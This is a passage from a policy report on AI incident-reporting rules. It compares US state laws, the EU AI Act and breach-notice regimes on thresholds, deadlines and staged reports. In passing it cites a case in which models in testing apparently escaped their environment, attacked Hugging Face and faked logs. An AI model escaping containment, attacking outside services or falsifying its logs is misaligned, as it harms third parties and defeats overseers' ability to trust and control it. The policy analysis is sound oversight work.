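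Federal critics object to having many state laws at all. The US government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it fears that such regulation will discourage development, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. State laws differ less on incident reporting than on many other subjects. New York's shorter deadline is one of the main remaining differences between its law and California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. A company can meet both deadlines by meeting New York's.

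Different thresholds would cause more trouble than different deadlines, because lawyers would have to analyse the same event separately for each state. The three states now share one definition, so if California alone widens its list of reportable incidents, the objection to a patchwork of state rules will become stronger. California could reduce this problem by copying the FRONTIER Act's definition, which keeps the familiar categories and cuts most of the conditions about harm. A federal law with a low threshold would remove the objection, but one that overrode state laws with a high threshold would leave officials with less information than they could have.

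AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, supports mandated transparency as "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. On that reasoning, a statute should set the basic duty and the deadline, and an agency should update the list of reportable events. New York's office already has some power to do this, but California would need a new act for each change.

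### A short notice followed by a full report

The US state laws require a report nearly as short as the early warning that NIS2 requires within 24 hours, but they do not require a fuller report afterward. Staging would therefore mean adding a second report, whether or not the first deadline changes.

The second document should answer questions like those Arnold and Llerena would put to OpenAI. They would ask how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions put strong pressure on the models to succeed at any cost, and how the models' safeguards differed from those of public versions. They would also ask how long detection took, whether the company had seen similar behaviour before, and what protections will be in place before testing resumes. A company could answer hardly any of these questions reliably in 48 or 72 hours.

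The second document needs a fixed deadline. Moran's bill requires supplements as new information becomes available, and CIRCIA requires them "promptly". Similarly open-ended standards allowed California's breach notices to be delayed for months, so NIS2's one-month limit is a better model. For the Hugging Face attack, a one-month deadline from OpenAI's discovery would have fallen on 20 August. METR published its findings about the faked logs on 26 August, so OpenAI might have needed to send a progress report before its final one. A month seems about right for a complicated case.

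Staging depends on legal protection like that in CIRCIA or Moran's bill, because a company may hesitate to file even a short notice if a court could later compare it with the full report. It can also become a routine, as under DORA, which requires a bank to file its intermediate report even when nothing has changed. Staging is popular, but none of the breach studies compared staged reports with single ones, so the case for it rests mostly on how investigations unfold.

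Officials would also need a way to sort the notices. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, counts triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It argues that the state must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, because SB 53 is meant to produce evidence from companies. One of the report's contributors now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which would sort the notices.

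A lower threshold would also help in Europe, though the problem there is different. The EU Code already has staged reports and a five-day limit for cyberattacks, but the legal duty to report depends on how the AI Act defines a serious incident. OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The paper attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the duty covers, and calls for a broader interpretation and stronger incentives to report voluntarily. The AI Office could publish such an interpretation without amending the Act.
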